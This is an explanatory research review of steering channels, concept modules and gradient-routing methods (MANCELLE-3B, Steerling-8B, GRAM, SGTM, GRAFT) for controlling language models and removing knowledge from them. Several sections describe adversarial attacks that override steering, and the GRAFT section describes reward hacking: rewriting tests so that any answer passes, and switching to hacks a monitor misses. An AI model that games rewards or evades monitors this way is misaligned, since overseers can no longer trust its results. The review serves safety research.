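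Steering from examples raised MANCELLE-3B's concept score from 0.27 to 1.31, and steering from a sentence raised it to 1.14. Most of the effect came near the top of the strength range. At strength 3, steering from examples scored only 0.37. Replies got somewhat worse as the strength rose, and their combined score for relevance and fluency fell from 1.33 without steering to 1.19 at full strength.

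The existing model closest to MANCELLE-3B is Pythia-2.8B, which is similar in size but was pretrained on 300 billion tokens rather than about 500 billion. Castillo and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia on the same conversations, excluding the steered ones. Steering it with a difference-in-means vector gave a concept score of 1.11, but the text was barely fluent, scoring 0.03 for fluency against 0.97 for MANCELLE-3B. Training a LoRA adapter for each concept gave a concept score of 0.89, and prompting gave 0.45.

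Prompting worked much better on two stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B, each trained on more than ten trillion tokens. It reached concept scores of 1.19 and 1.21, close enough to 1.31 that the differences could be noise. Their replies were also clearly better, with combined scores of 1.70 and 1.62.

These frozen-model baselines include neither PrOSV nor HyperSteer, so MANCELLE-3B's lead over a difference-in-means vector may come partly from faults in the vector.

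Castillo and colleagues also built two tougher baselines by training Pythia further on the steered conversations. Prompt SFT, which had an instruction in the prompt describing each reply's theme, reached a concept score of 1.61, the highest of any method. SteerLM SFT, which had a list of conditioning units in the prompt, reached 1.13. The test favoured Prompt SFT because its instructions had the same format in training and testing, while MANCELLE-3B was trained on signals extracted from the reply itself but tested with signals computed in another way. Even so, the result shows that the right fine-tuning data can make a model strongly steerable without a separate channel.

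The channel can also suppress a concept, which safety developers often want to do. Reversing the concept's signal did this with less damage to fluency than the baselines caused. The sentence-based method failed at suppression, and an instruction to avoid a concept made the model produce more of it, because the network that translates sentences into units encoded the topic but not the negation.

### What survives an attack

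For the adversarial tests, Castillo and colleagues used 50 of the concepts and set each method to the strength that best balanced concept and fluency. The adversary tried to remove the concept from the reply. In one test, a language model searched for text that would do this, and in another, they trained a language model to write such text. The harshest test used soft prompts, which are inputs optimised as raw numbers instead of words. An ordinary user can't send these, but they give a rough upper limit on what text could achieve.

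The table shows the concept score after each attack. Unsteered replies score just under 0.3. Each test had its own run without an attack, so the starting scores varied slightly. The table gives the starting scores from the text search.

| Model and control | No attack | Text search | Trained attacker | Soft prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MANCELLE-3B, channel set from examples | 1.33 | 1.23 | 1.33 | 1.06 |
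| MANCELLE-3B, channel set from a sentence | 1.16 | 1.02 | 1.16 | 0.97 |
| Pythia, Prompt SFT | 1.66 | 1.41 | 1.14 | 0.56 |
| Pythia, SteerLM SFT | 1.26 | 0.92 | 1.01 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, prompting | 1.24 | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| SmolLM3-3B, prompting | 1.22 | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.41 |

Under the text search, MANCELLE-3B kept 92% of its concept score when the signal came from examples and 88% when it came from a sentence. Prompting kept 26% on Qwen and 19% on SmolLM3. These percentages overstate how much of prompting's effect survived, since Qwen's remaining score of 0.32 is about what it gets with no steering.

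The two baselines trained on steered conversations did much better than ordinary prompting in this test. Prompt SFT kept 85% of its score and SteerLM SFT kept 73%. Prompt SFT also ended with more of the concept in its replies than MANCELLE-3B (1.41 against 1.23). Fine-tuning on steered data therefore provides much of the protection against this kind of adversary, even when the control is in the prompt next to the adversary's text.

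The methods differed under stronger adversaries. Castillo and colleagues counted a concept as broken if its score fell by at least 0.5 while the reply stayed reasonably fluent, and excluded concepts that a method had barely steered to begin with. The trained attacker broke 21 of 47 concepts under Prompt SFT and 11 of 33 under SteerLM SFT. On MANCELLE-3B, it broke 2 of 37 with signals from examples and 1 of 33 with signals from sentences, though the attacker did make the model slightly worse at following instructions.

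The gap between MANCELLE-3B and the two fine-tuned baselines grew further with soft prompts. MANCELLE-3B kept 81% of its score with either kind of signal. When the soft prompts had to be mixtures of real tokens, it kept 91% with one kind of signal and 92% with the other. The baselines kept between 33% and 42% across both versions of the test.

The 81% depends on limiting what the adversary could change. In most models, a token enters the network as a single vector. In MANCELLE-3B, each token supplies 15, and 14 of them feed directly into attention layers throughout the network. To make the attack comparable with attacks on other models, Castillo and colleagues let the adversary choose one vector and calculated the rest from it. When the adversary could choose all 15, MANCELLE-3B kept only 28% of its score. Real text can't produce the vectors that this attack found, so the weakness matters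 mainly if an adversary can feed vectors directly into the model.

An adversary who can change activations is harder to stop. Castillo and colleagues subtracted each concept's difference-in-means direction from the residual stream and measured how much of the concept they could remove before fluency dropped by more than a fifth. They removed 39% when the channel's signal came from examples and 23% when it came from a sentence. They removed 51% to 65% when the concept was induced by ordinary difference-in-means steering, but only 11% and 16% when it was induced by prompting on Qwen and SmolLM3. The built-in channel was therefore no better protected than the ordinary methods as a group. This is expected from the architecture, because the channel can affect the output only through the residual stream, which the adversary changes directly.

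A prompt could also, in principle, influence the channel indirectly, because the model predicts its own signals from the text. All the attacks were run with the channel at full strength, where the developer's signal replaces those predictions in the reply. If a developer used a lower strength to get better text, prompts could still have some influence. Castillo and colleagues expect that exploiting this would require access to the model's internals, but they didn't test it at lower strengths.

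### The matched comparison

MANCELLE-3B differs from Pythia, Qwen and SmolLM3 in its training data, tokenizer and architecture, so comparing it with them can't isolate the effect of the channel. Castillo and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, MANCELLE-400M, and two controls without an encoder. One control has 399 million parameters, close to MANCELLE-400M's 412 million, and therefore a larger decoder. The other has the same decoder as MANCELLE-400M and 286 million parameters. All three models had the same training documents and fine-tuning stage. Weight decay, which keeps weights small, was off for MANCELLE-400M but on for the 399-million-parameter control, so the two aren't perfectly matched.

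With signals from examples, MANCELLE-400M reached a concept score of 1.51 and a fluency of 0.85. On the larger control, LoRA reached a concept score of 0.93 and prompting 0.76, both with slightly better fluency than MANCELLE-400M. Difference in means reached 1.43, but its fluency was 0.05. The smaller control gave nearly the same results, so the advantage doesn't depend on how one matches the models. After the attacks through the model's input, MANCELLE-400M's concept score was still between 1.25 and 1.50, while no method on either control ended above 0.93.

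This is good evidence that a built-in channel steers more strongly than the usual methods do on an equivalent model. The evidence on robustness is weaker, because the controls kept about the same share of their starting scores as MANCELLE-400M did. Castillo and colleagues compare the scores themselves because the controls had little steering to lose. But a method that starts higher and loses the same share steers more strongly without necessarily being harder to override.

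The matched study also leaves out the most competitive baseline. The controls' fine-tuning data included the steered conversations, but the prompts didn't state the theme of each reply, so the controls couldn't learn to follow it as Prompt SFT did. A comparison with an encoder of the same size attached to a finished, frozen model would also be useful. Castillo and colleagues cite a recent design that adds cross-attention layers for the system prompt to a frozen model, but they don't use it as a baseline. Without such a comparison, we can't tell whether the channel works well because the model was trained with it or only because it is large and separate from the text.

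### What the channel costs

MANCELLE-3B scored 0.317 on ChatCORE, slightly below the fine-tuned Pythia's 0.338. ChatCORE is an average over six ability tests on which random guessing scores zero. Castillo and colleagues attribute the gap to repeated data, since MANCELLE-3B was trained on the same 54 billion tokens of text almost ten times.

The smaller models make this explanation look incomplete. MANCELLE-400M scored 0.154, while the 399-million-parameter control, trained on the same documents for the same number of steps, scored 0.221. The encoder's share of the parameters doesn't explain the gap either, because the control with an identical decoder and no encoder scored 0.213. The channel itself may therefore lower performance, possibly because the model learned from accurate signals and then has to use its own less accurate predictions. MANCELLE-3B's score rose to 0.349 when it received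 the true signals, although those signals leak information about the answers.

The steering tests don't show whether the model depends on the channel, because at strength 0 the channel is still running on the model's own predictions. A developer who wanted to remove the channel would need to know how the model behaves with no signal at all.

Labelling the training text took 5% to 10% of the compute budget, and the labelled dataset filled 2.7 terabytes. The share was this low only because the model trained on the same text many times. Labelling enough text for a single pass would take around half as much compute as the pretraining run, according to Castillo and colleagues.

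### A concept module that needed practice

An interface can be present throughout pretraining and still steer poorly. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, ran into this with Steerling-8B, a model from the company Guide Labs. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which means that it generates text by filling in masked tokens, in its case in blocks of 64. Between its last layer and its output matrix sits a concept module, which splits the final activation h into three parts:

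h = k + u + ε.

The vector k is a weighted sum of directions for known concepts, drawn from a library of more than 33,000. The vector u is a similar sum for concepts the model learns on its own, and ε is the remainder. The output matrix is linear, so anyone can calculate exactly how much each concept added to the score of each possible next token.

Madsen and colleagues trained the module and the rest of the model together on 1.2 trillion tokens. Besides training the model to predict text, they trained the module to detect the right known concepts, leave little in ε, and keep k and u from encoding the same information. The concept labels came from an automatic annotator and applied to whole passages.

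Madsen and colleagues steered the model by adding a concept's own direction to the activations at several layers. They expected this to work well because the model already used that direction, so it didn't have to be estimated after training. In a test on 72 concepts, steering brought out the concepts more strongly than prompting did but harmed the text so much that prompting scored better overall. About a third of the concepts never became active in the module at any steering strength. They concluded that the model couldn't respond properly because no concept directions had been added to its activations during pretraining.

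They then ran four short phases of further training in which they added concept directions at positions where the text expressed those concepts. Two extra losses trained the module to detect the added concept and the model to favour words associated with it. To measure the effect, they ran the same 10 billion tokens of further training with and without these phases.

| Steerling-8B | Concept (0–2) | Quality (0–2) | Harmonic mean |
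|---|---|---|---|
| After pretraining, prompted | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| After pretraining, steered | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| 10 billion more tokens, no steering practice, steered | 1.208 | 0.989 | 1.088 |
| 10 billion more tokens, with steering practice, steered | 1.244 | 1.139 | 1.189 |
| Final base model, steered | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

Steering practice mainly improved the quality of the steered text and raised the concept score only slightly. Scores on five ability tests barely changed. Further training without steering practice, but with better data and several changes to the training recipe, raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208. The final model's overall steering score was still about the same as the score prompting had achieved before the extra training.

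The comparison with and without practice is well matched, but both models contain the module, so it doesn't show whether building the module in was worthwhile. Testing that would require a comparison with an ordinary steering vector on an equivalent model without the module. Madsen and colleagues trained many smaller models with and without the module, but used them to study prediction and interpretability, not steering. They found that the module caused a small loss in compute efficiency, which didn't grow with scale. The steering tests also involved no adversary, so they don't show whether the module would hold up against one as MANCELLE-3B's channel did.

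The difference between the two models fits the toy example from the first section, in which the handle worked only when training paired it with different targets. During training, MANCELLE-3B received a different signal for every segment, and a developer later steers it through that same input. Steerling-8B learned to detect concepts, but steering it meant adding a direction to its activations, which its training had not included. How well steering works seems to depend on whether training included the operation that the developer later performs.

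### Fixing a concept's place in advance

Both models need labels for large amounts of text. Fraser and Wielopolski (2025), in *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations*, asked how few labels are needed to put one concept in a known place. They used tiny autoencoders that compress a colour into four or five numbers and reconstruct it. The compressed vector z always has length 1, so each colour is a point on a sphere.

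They chose a direction v for red before training. For examples labelled red, they added a penalty of 1 − z·v, which is zero when z points exactly along v. Only about 83 of the 96,064 training examples (0.09%) had this label. Another penalty spread the colours over the sphere.

A developer can then suppress red by subtracting the part of z that points along v:

z′ = z − (z·v)v.

In the model that Fraser and Wielopolski selected, this raised the reconstruction error for red from 0.00 to 0.28. Replacing pure red with middle grey would give an error of 0.25, so almost none of the colour was left. The errors for lime, cyan, purple, black, grey and white stayed at 0.00.

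Permanent removal was harder because cyan, red's opposite, used the same dimension as red. Setting that dimension's weights to zero raised the error by 0.33 for red and by 0.34 for cyan. A second design fixed this by pushing all colours away from red's dimension during training and pulling only the labelled examples back. Removing the dimension then raised red's error by 0.34 and left cyan's at 0.00. Temporary suppression therefore requires a concept to have a predictable location, and clean deletion also requires that nothing else uses that location.

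These figures come from the best of 60 training runs for each design. Across all runs, suppression in the simpler design was consistently selective, while deletion in the second design varied much more. The main experiments compare the two anchored designs with each other, so they show that anchoring can work, but not that it beats training an ordinary autoencoder and finding the direction for red afterwards.

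Fraser and Wielopolski haven't tried the method on a transformer. Their autoencoder forces all information through a few numbers, but a transformer's residual stream carries information past each layer, so a model with a concept anchored at one layer might still represent it elsewhere too.

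## Can a module trained with the model be switched off more cleanly than an adapter added later?

Fraser and Wielopolski chose in advance where their network would represent red. A developer can also choose which weights learn from which examples. If only one small part of a model learns from virology papers, deleting that part should remove most of the model's knowledge of virology and little else. Deleting an adapter can have the same effect, and adapters are easier to build. A built-in part is therefore worth building only if it offers something an adapter doesn't.

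### Deciding which weights learn from an example

In ordinary training, every example updates every weight. The training program calculates a gradient, which is a list of numbers showing how the error on that example would change if each weight changed, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, introduced a way to restrict these updates. In its simplest form, each example has a label, and the label determines a mask m that multiplies the gradient:

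change in weights = −η × m × gradient.

η is the learning rate, which sets the size of each step. The example updates a weight as usual if its m is 1 and leaves it unchanged if its m is 0. The mask affects only these updates, so the model still uses the whole network to predict the text.

Cloud and colleagues make a subject removable by adding extra neurons to some layers and training the model from scratch, routing labelled text on that subject to the extra neurons. They then delete those neurons. They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, and counted any story that mentioned forests, trees or woodland as part of the subject. Deleting the neurons did some general damage to the model, so they then trained it for a few steps on the other stories.

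When every tree story had a label, filtering those stories out before training worked better than routing, because a filtered model was the hardest to retrain. When some labels were missing, routing removed more of the subject than filtering did, even after an attempt at retraining. But routing also made the model worse at the other stories, and the harm grew as the researchers routed more of the data.

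Cloud and colleagues attribute the result with missing labels to an effect they call absorption. Suppose half of the tree stories have labels. The extra neurons learn about trees from those stories, and they are also active when the model reads an unlabelled tree story. They help predict that story, which reduces the error and leaves the other weights less to learn about trees. An older design called DEMix, which runs a separate expert for each kind of text, doesn't have this effect. Its tree expert is off during unlabelled tree stories, so the general expert has to learn about trees. In the same tests, deleting the tree expert removed the model's knowledge of trees only when every tree story had a label.

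Routing can also put a concept in a known place, as Fraser and Wielopolski did in their autoencoders. Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter transformer while routing the word "California" to a single entry of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Words such as "Oregon" and "Sacramento" also became associated with that entry, though they had not been routed to it. Adding a number to the entry makes the model write about California. The study gives examples of the steered text but doesn't compare steering through this entry with using an ordinary steering vector.

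Removal was messy in their largest test of this early version. They routed 20 words related to virology to a few neurons in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on virology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so it initially harmed general ability more than virology. After a short repair on web text and an attempt to retrain the model on two virology examples, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on virology, but only 0.03 above it on web text.

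### Built-in modules against adapters

Roland and colleagues developed routing into a method they call GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), published in July 2026. Their study is the closest thing to a direct test of this section's question. In GRAM, the small subject modules from the first section sit beside each layer's main MLP, the core:

output = core(h) + m₁·module₁(h) + m₂·module₂(h) + …

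Each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. The developer sets these values, and there is no learned router.

Roland and colleagues mainly compare GRAM with a set of LoRA adapters. They train a model on general text only, freeze it, and train one adapter per subject on a mix of general text and text on that subject. Each adapter has the same number of parameters as a GRAM module, and each method uses as much compute as training one ordinary model.

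The frozen model in this comparison was never trained on the sensitive text, so switching off all the adapters removes the sensitive knowledge completely if the labels are right. A developer with an ordinary finished model, which has already been trained on the virology papers, can't get this result by adding an adapter. The LoRA method and GRAM both require the developer to choose and label the sensitive subjects before pretraining.

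The study also uses data filtering and MaxEnt as reference points. Data filtering trains a separate model for each combination of subjects, so five combinations take five times as much compute. MaxEnt is an unlearning method that takes a model trained on everything and trains it further to be as uncertain as possible on the text it should forget.

### Measuring removal in compute

Raw losses are hard to compare, because a model improves quickly at first and very slowly near the end of training. Roland and colleagues therefore convert each loss into the amount of training that it represents. They train a baseline model on all the data, record its loss on each subject about 100 times along the way, and fit a smooth curve to the results. The compute ratio is then

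CR = (baseline steps needed to reach the model's loss) / (baseline steps needed to reach the baseline's final loss).

A ratio of 0.6 on virology means the model predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did 60% of the way through its training. Developers want ratios near 1 on general text and the subjects they keep, and low ratios on the subjects they remove. Even a model trained on perfectly filtered data has a ratio well above zero on a removed subject, because it learns grammar, common words and some related facts from general text.

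The first test used 26-million-parameter models and short children's stories on 48 topics, four of which were removable. The table gives the average compute ratios. The last column gives the ratios after the researchers fine-tuned each model on 128 samples from each removed topic to see how much came back.

| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
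|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA on a frozen core | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA seems to remove the most, but its model is also worse at general stories, because training the adapters uses compute that would otherwise train the core. A crude correction is to divide the score on removed topics by the score on general stories. This gives about 0.82 for LoRA and GRAM and 0.81 for filtering, so the three methods are about equally selective by this measure. MaxEnt is clearly worse, since fine-tuning brought back nearly everything MaxEnt had removed.

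One of the removable topics was alien encounters, and one test story began with a boy waking to a strange whirring noise. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard when the alien module was on, and with a coherent passage about tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

### A near tie on realistic subjects

The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters. They trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code. The general data included papers in the same format as the virology papers, so a model couldn't improve on virology just by learning that format.

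When every document had a label, GRAM and LoRA performed about equally on general text, kept subjects and removed subjects, and both were close to data filtering. With the virology module or adapter switched on, the ratio for virology was about 0.98 in GRAM and 0.95 in LoRA. A developer could also set either one to an intermediate strength. As the strength increased, performance on its subject improved smoothly while performance on general text stayed flat. Unlearning again failed to last, as fine-tuning on about half a million tokens reversed most of it.

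So with good labels, training the modules with the model didn't make removal cleaner. Roland and colleagues point out that the conditions suited LoRA, because each adapter was trained on only a little text, in a single pass. Low-rank adapters may work less well for larger subjects, which this experiment didn't test.

The study also separates the effect of the training method from that of the added part's shape. Using 100-million-parameter models, the researchers built GRAM's modules as LoRA adapters and, conversely, attached small MLPs to a frozen core. The shape of the parts made little difference compared with when and how they were trained, so any gap between GRAM and LoRA probably comes from the training.

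### When the core depends on its modules

Two settings control how GRAM's core and modules grow together, and the tests with children's stories show what each one does.

The first setting, core robustness, is the probability that a randomly chosen module is on while the model trains on general text. At 0, the core never trains on general text with a module on, and it scores 0.98 on general stories when it runs alone but 0.87 when one of the modules is on. Between 0.4 and 0.8, the two scores meet at about 0.93. At 1, a module is on for every general text example, and the core's score drops to 0.79 when the developer switches all the modules off.

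This is dependence, as in the toy example from the first section, but here it appears even though the module kept changing. Presumably the core comes to rely on something that all the modules supply. Leaving the modules off for part of the training prevents this, but the resulting core is slightly weaker than one trained entirely without modules.

The second setting, auxiliary spread, is the probability that text on a sensitive subject also updates the core and the other shared weights. The subject's own module always learns from it. Raising this probability from 0 to 1 improved the ratio on kept topics from 0.88 to 1.04 and on general stories from 0.90 to 0.97, because the shared weights learned from more text. But it also raised the ratio on removed topics from 0.69 to 0.89, and fine-tuning then raised it to 0.97. A developer therefore has to choose between better performance with a module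 on and more complete removal with it off. In the 800-million-parameter model, Roland and colleagues set auxiliary spread to 0.5 and core robustness to 0.2.

### Several modules at once

A hospital might need a model that knows virology and Lisp but not nuclear physics. Four modules that can each be switched on or off allow 16 combinations from one training run, provided the modules work together.

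GRAM's modules worked together, although the model had never trained with all four on. The compute ratio on virology was about the same with all four on as with only the virology module on. When Roland and colleagues switched on all four LoRA adapters and added up their outputs, performance fell in every category. Steering vectors have a similar weakness. The pairs of writing-style vectors in the second section interfered with each other in every method that Subbiah and colleagues tried.

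Nobody has clearly explained why GRAM does better here. It may be because GRAM's core was trained with every module, while the frozen core was trained without any adapters and each adapter was trained without the others. The researchers haven't tested this, and it wouldn't fully explain how modules that never ran together during training can run together afterwards.

Using many modules also seems manageable. In a test with children's stories, the number of removable topics rose from 4 to 20 while their total share of the training text stayed at 20%. Ratios on kept topics stayed around 0.9. Ratios on removed topics ranged from about 0.65 to 0.74, rising slightly as the same amount of text was divided among more topics.

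### What happens to text without a label

Labelling a whole pretraining corpus is difficult, and a classifier will miss some of the relevant documents. Roland and colleagues tested the effect of missing labels by hiding half of them when training models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA had to treat unlabelled documents as general text, so the core was trained on half of the virology papers before it was frozen. GRAM switched on the core and all the modules for unlabelled documents and trained them all.

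With every removable part switched off, the ratio on removed subjects, where lower is better, was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and LoRA. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, scoring 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering. The result on removed subjects is the study's strongest evidence that training the parts together can make removal cleaner, and it fits absorption well. The virology module was already good at virology when the model trained on an unlabelled virology paper, so the module took up much of what the model learned from it. LoRA can't benefit from this because its core finishes training before any adapter exists.

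GRAM needed much smaller modules to work well with missing labels, at 1.25% of the size of the baseline's MLP compared with 10% in the main experiment. Roland and colleagues evaluated only the version with all modules off. A developer who wants to give approved users access to virology knowledge also needs to know how well these smaller modules work when they are on.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, studied missing labels in more detail with a method called SGTM (selective gradient masking). SGTM adds no modules. It reserves a small part of each layer, such as one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 neurons in the MLP, and treats text in three ways:

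| Text | While predicting | What learns |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | Whole model is on | Only the reserved part |
| Labelled as safe | Reserved part is off | Only the rest of the model |
| Unlabelled | Whole model is on | Everything |

SGTM masks the weights' gradients directly. The 2024 version blocked the gradient at a layer's output, which also changed what earlier layers learned and still let some sensitive text update weights outside the reserved region.

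Shilov and colleagues measured how much gets past the reserved part by training 64-million-parameter models on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the researchers deleted the reserved part, the model was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. The leakage was therefore 0.965 million/144 million, or about 0.7%. Data filtering has a leakage of 100% by this definition, since an ordinary model learns from everything the filter misses. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was lower in larger models, but the largest had only 64 million parameters.

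The researchers also tested for absorption directly by removing all the masks from a trained model and measuring how strongly new text would update each part relative to the size of its weights. As absorption predicts, Spanish text would mostly update the reserved part and English text would mostly update the rest. However, Spanish text would also update the rest of the model almost as strongly as English text would. Shilov and colleagues suggest that the direction of these updates may matter more than their size. The leakage results show that the unlabelled Spanish stays contained, but it is less certain that absorption is the reason.

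### Bringing a removed subject back

An adversary with access to a model's weights can try to restore a removed subject by retraining the model. Shilov and colleagues tested this with 254-million-parameter models trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the subject to remove. They fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other articles until it predicted biology text as well as a model from which biology had never been removed.

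| Method | Fine-tuning steps to recover biology |
|---|---|
| RMU, an unlearning method for finished models | 50 |
| Filtering out biology | 325 |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 350 |
| SGTM | 350 |

SGTM's model was slightly worse on general topics, as if it had been trained with about 5% less compute, and this alone might have made it relearn more slowly. The researchers therefore repeated the test with filtered models stopped early, at the same general loss as SGTM's. SGTM's advantage over ordinary filtering then disappeared. Its model regained biology faster at first, and then both recovered at the same rate. A model trained with SGTM thus resists relearning about as well as one never trained on the biology articles, and far better than one put through unlearning.

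This version has a serious drawback for anyone who wants to switch the subject on for some users. Before the deletion, the model was so poor at biology that an ordinary model could match it with 85% less compute. The reserved part was small, and no other weights could learn from labelled biology text. With a larger reserved part and some shared weights open to biology text, an ordinary model could match it with 30% less compute. Removal was then somewhat weaker, at 88% compared with 95% for filtering. Roland and colleagues found the same trade-off when they changed auxiliary spread.

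In the fully labelled GRAM experiments, a module trained with the model and an adapter added later to a properly labelled core resisted relearning about equally. Neither study of SGTM nor the half-labelled GRAM experiment includes this comparison.

Both GRAM and LoRA seem to work better in larger models. Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the data in proportion, and kept virology while removing the other three subjects. Larger models had lower ratios on the removed subjects, and GRAM and LoRA stayed close to filtering at every size. This is probably because small models mostly learn general features of language, which carry over to any subject, while large models learn more that is specific to the subject. Resistance to fine-tuning also improved, but the researchers used the same half-million tokens for every model, so the attack shrank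 relative to the training data. They ran the two largest sizes only once. At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's score on virology was higher than intended because they had corrected a flaw in how the program combined gradients but kept a setting that compensated for the flaw.

All these results come from models straight after pretraining, and they measure how well a model predicts text, not whether it can help with a task. Developers then use instruction tuning and reinforcement learning to teach their models to follow requests. Roland and colleagues say they don't know how this later training affects GRAM or the LoRA version, and that it could strengthen or weaken the separation. This is a large gap in the evidence, since almost nobody deploys a language model without such training.

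### A disposable adapter for reward hacking

Routing can also begin after pretraining. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it to remove reward hacking, a behaviour that appears during reinforcement learning, where a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Reward hacking means earning the reward in a way the developer didn't intend, such as rewriting a test so that any answer passes.

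The GRAFT method attaches two small MLP adapters to every layer of a frozen model, one for behaviour to keep and one that is disposable. Both are on while the model attempts its tasks. A monitor flags some of the attempts that contain reward hacking. Flagged attempts update only the disposable adapter, at double strength, while the rest update both. After training, the developer deletes the disposable adapter.

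GRAFT trains two adapters together, keeping one and removing the other, so it raises the same question on a smaller scale. It isn't co-training in the strict sense, because the original weights never change.

Developers usually use a monitor by taking away the reward when it flags something, but this also rewards any hack the monitor misses. Ward and colleagues showed this with Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle in which the model had to return both its solution and the code for testing it. The monitor recognised only one kind of hack. With a penalty for flagged attempts, the model gave up that kind and used another on about 26% of its attempts, so a developer who relied on the monitor would have seen no hacking.

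In GRAFT, flagged hacks still earn their full reward, so training puts little pressure on the model to develop subtler ones. The update from flagged attempts is doubled for the same reason. These attempts update only one of the two adapters, so without the doubling they would influence the model less, which would act as a mild penalty.

With both adapters on, the trained model hacked on up to 38% of attempts. After the researchers deleted the disposable adapter, it hacked on 1.6%, compared with 4.7% before this training. It also solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than the original model in a version of the task where hacking was impossible. A run with the same two adapters but no routing learned the puzzles equally well but still hacked on about 22% of attempts after the deletion. This well-matched comparison shows that including a removable part isn't enough to confine a behaviour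 to it. Preventative steering reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and it left the model worse at the puzzles than GRAFT did.

However, GRAFT's lead depended on the task. When only half of the puzzles allowed hacking, inoculation prompting did equally well. This simpler method includes a request to hack in the training prompts and removes it afterwards.

Ward and colleagues also trained Qwen3-32B on recorded coding sessions. Half of the sessions contained reward hacking, but only a fifth of the hacking sessions were labelled. They then gave the models 99 new tasks with a prompt that told them to cheat. GRAFT's model never cheated. The original model cheated on about 30% of the tasks, as did a model trained only on honest sessions, and the version without routing cheated on about 80%. It isn't always desirable for a model to ignore its instructions, but GRAFT's result does show that the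 behaviour had gone. Without the prompt, most of the models hacked on fewer than 5% of tasks, and the differences between them were unclear.

In one of this experiment's baselines, the researchers trained the disposable adapter first, on labelled hacks only, and froze it before training the adapter they meant to keep. GRAFT did better than this baseline, which suggests that training the two adapters together helps. However, the evidence is thin because each method had only one training run.

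Absorption could explain the advantage, but Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for it weak. In some early experiments, they didn't find the clear difference in update sizes that Shilov and colleagues had reported. They offer two other explanations. The model may try fewer unflagged hacks when flagged ones are already rewarded, though this explanation can't apply to recorded sessions. Or the disposable adapter may make all hacks likely, so that training on an unflagged one changes the other adapter little.

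The shape of the adapters mattered in this study, unlike in GRAM. LoRA adapters separated the behaviours less well than small MLPs. Suppose that two adapters change the same weight matrix W, giving W + Δ₁ + Δ₂. The loss depends only on the sum, so

∂L/∂Δ₁ = ∂L/∂Δ₂.

If each Δ could be any matrix, every unflagged attempt would update both adapters identically and make them more alike. Real LoRA adapters are low-rank, so Ward and colleagues expect a weaker form of this problem. Small MLPs avoid it because they have their own internal neurons.

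### Practice with the part switched off

Each of these methods helps the model work without its removable part. The 2024 version repairs the model after the deletion, SGTM switches off the reserved part for text labelled as safe, and GRAM leaves its modules off for much of the general text.

GRAFT uses what Ward and colleagues call anchor updates. For a small share of the training, they switch off the disposable adapter and train only the one they will keep, on tasks that can't be hacked. For the number puzzles, these tasks were ordinary programming problems, and the anchor updates made no significant difference. The model solved 77.8% of the puzzles and hacked on 0.4% of attempts without the updates, compared with 79.2% and 1.6% with them.

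Anchor updates mattered much more in a set of six toy tasks for a model with 135 million parameters. In one task, the model answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and got a bonus for adding words like "actually" or "indeed". The monitor could recognise "actually" but not "indeed". Without anchor updates, the final model's performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks, and below the untrained model's in a third. Presumably, some of what the model needed to answer correctly had ended up in the disposable adapter, which also learns from every unflagged attempt.

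Even with anchor updates, deleting the disposable adapter sometimes hurt performance. Ward and colleagues tested the model from the number puzzles on other programming tasks. When the prompts resembled those from training, the adapter increased hacking, and deleting it returned the hacking rate to about the original model's level. In four variants with less familiar prompts, the adapter caused almost no extra hacking, and deleting it lowered performance by 3 to 7 percentage points.

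Realistic tasks that can't be hacked may be hard to find. In the toy experiments, the researchers used the original tasks as anchors and penalised flagged hacks. With the recorded coding sessions, they used a random 1% of the unlabelled data as anchors, some of which contained hacking. Both approaches worked, but the researchers warn that the second is riskier in reinforcement learning, because a hack rewarded during an anchor update becomes more common in later attempts.

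## Does a model trained with a control vector in place come to depend on it?

GRAM and SGTM train a model partly without its removable part, but preventative steering keeps the unwanted trait's vector on throughout fine-tuning, so the model is never trained without it. The developer wants the trait to drop when the vector is removed, as the output did in the always-on case of the toy example. But useful behaviour might drop too, or the trait might stay in the model and come back in some situations.

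### Adding a trait to keep it out

Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) proposed the method for traits such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) and hallucination (making things up). A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, computed by difference in means from answers that show the trait and answers that don't. The researchers fine-tuned two openly available models on data that brings out these traits, such as wrong answers to math questions. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning reduced the trait but also lowered the MMLU score. Adding the vector during fine-tuning kept the trait low with little or no loss on MMLU.

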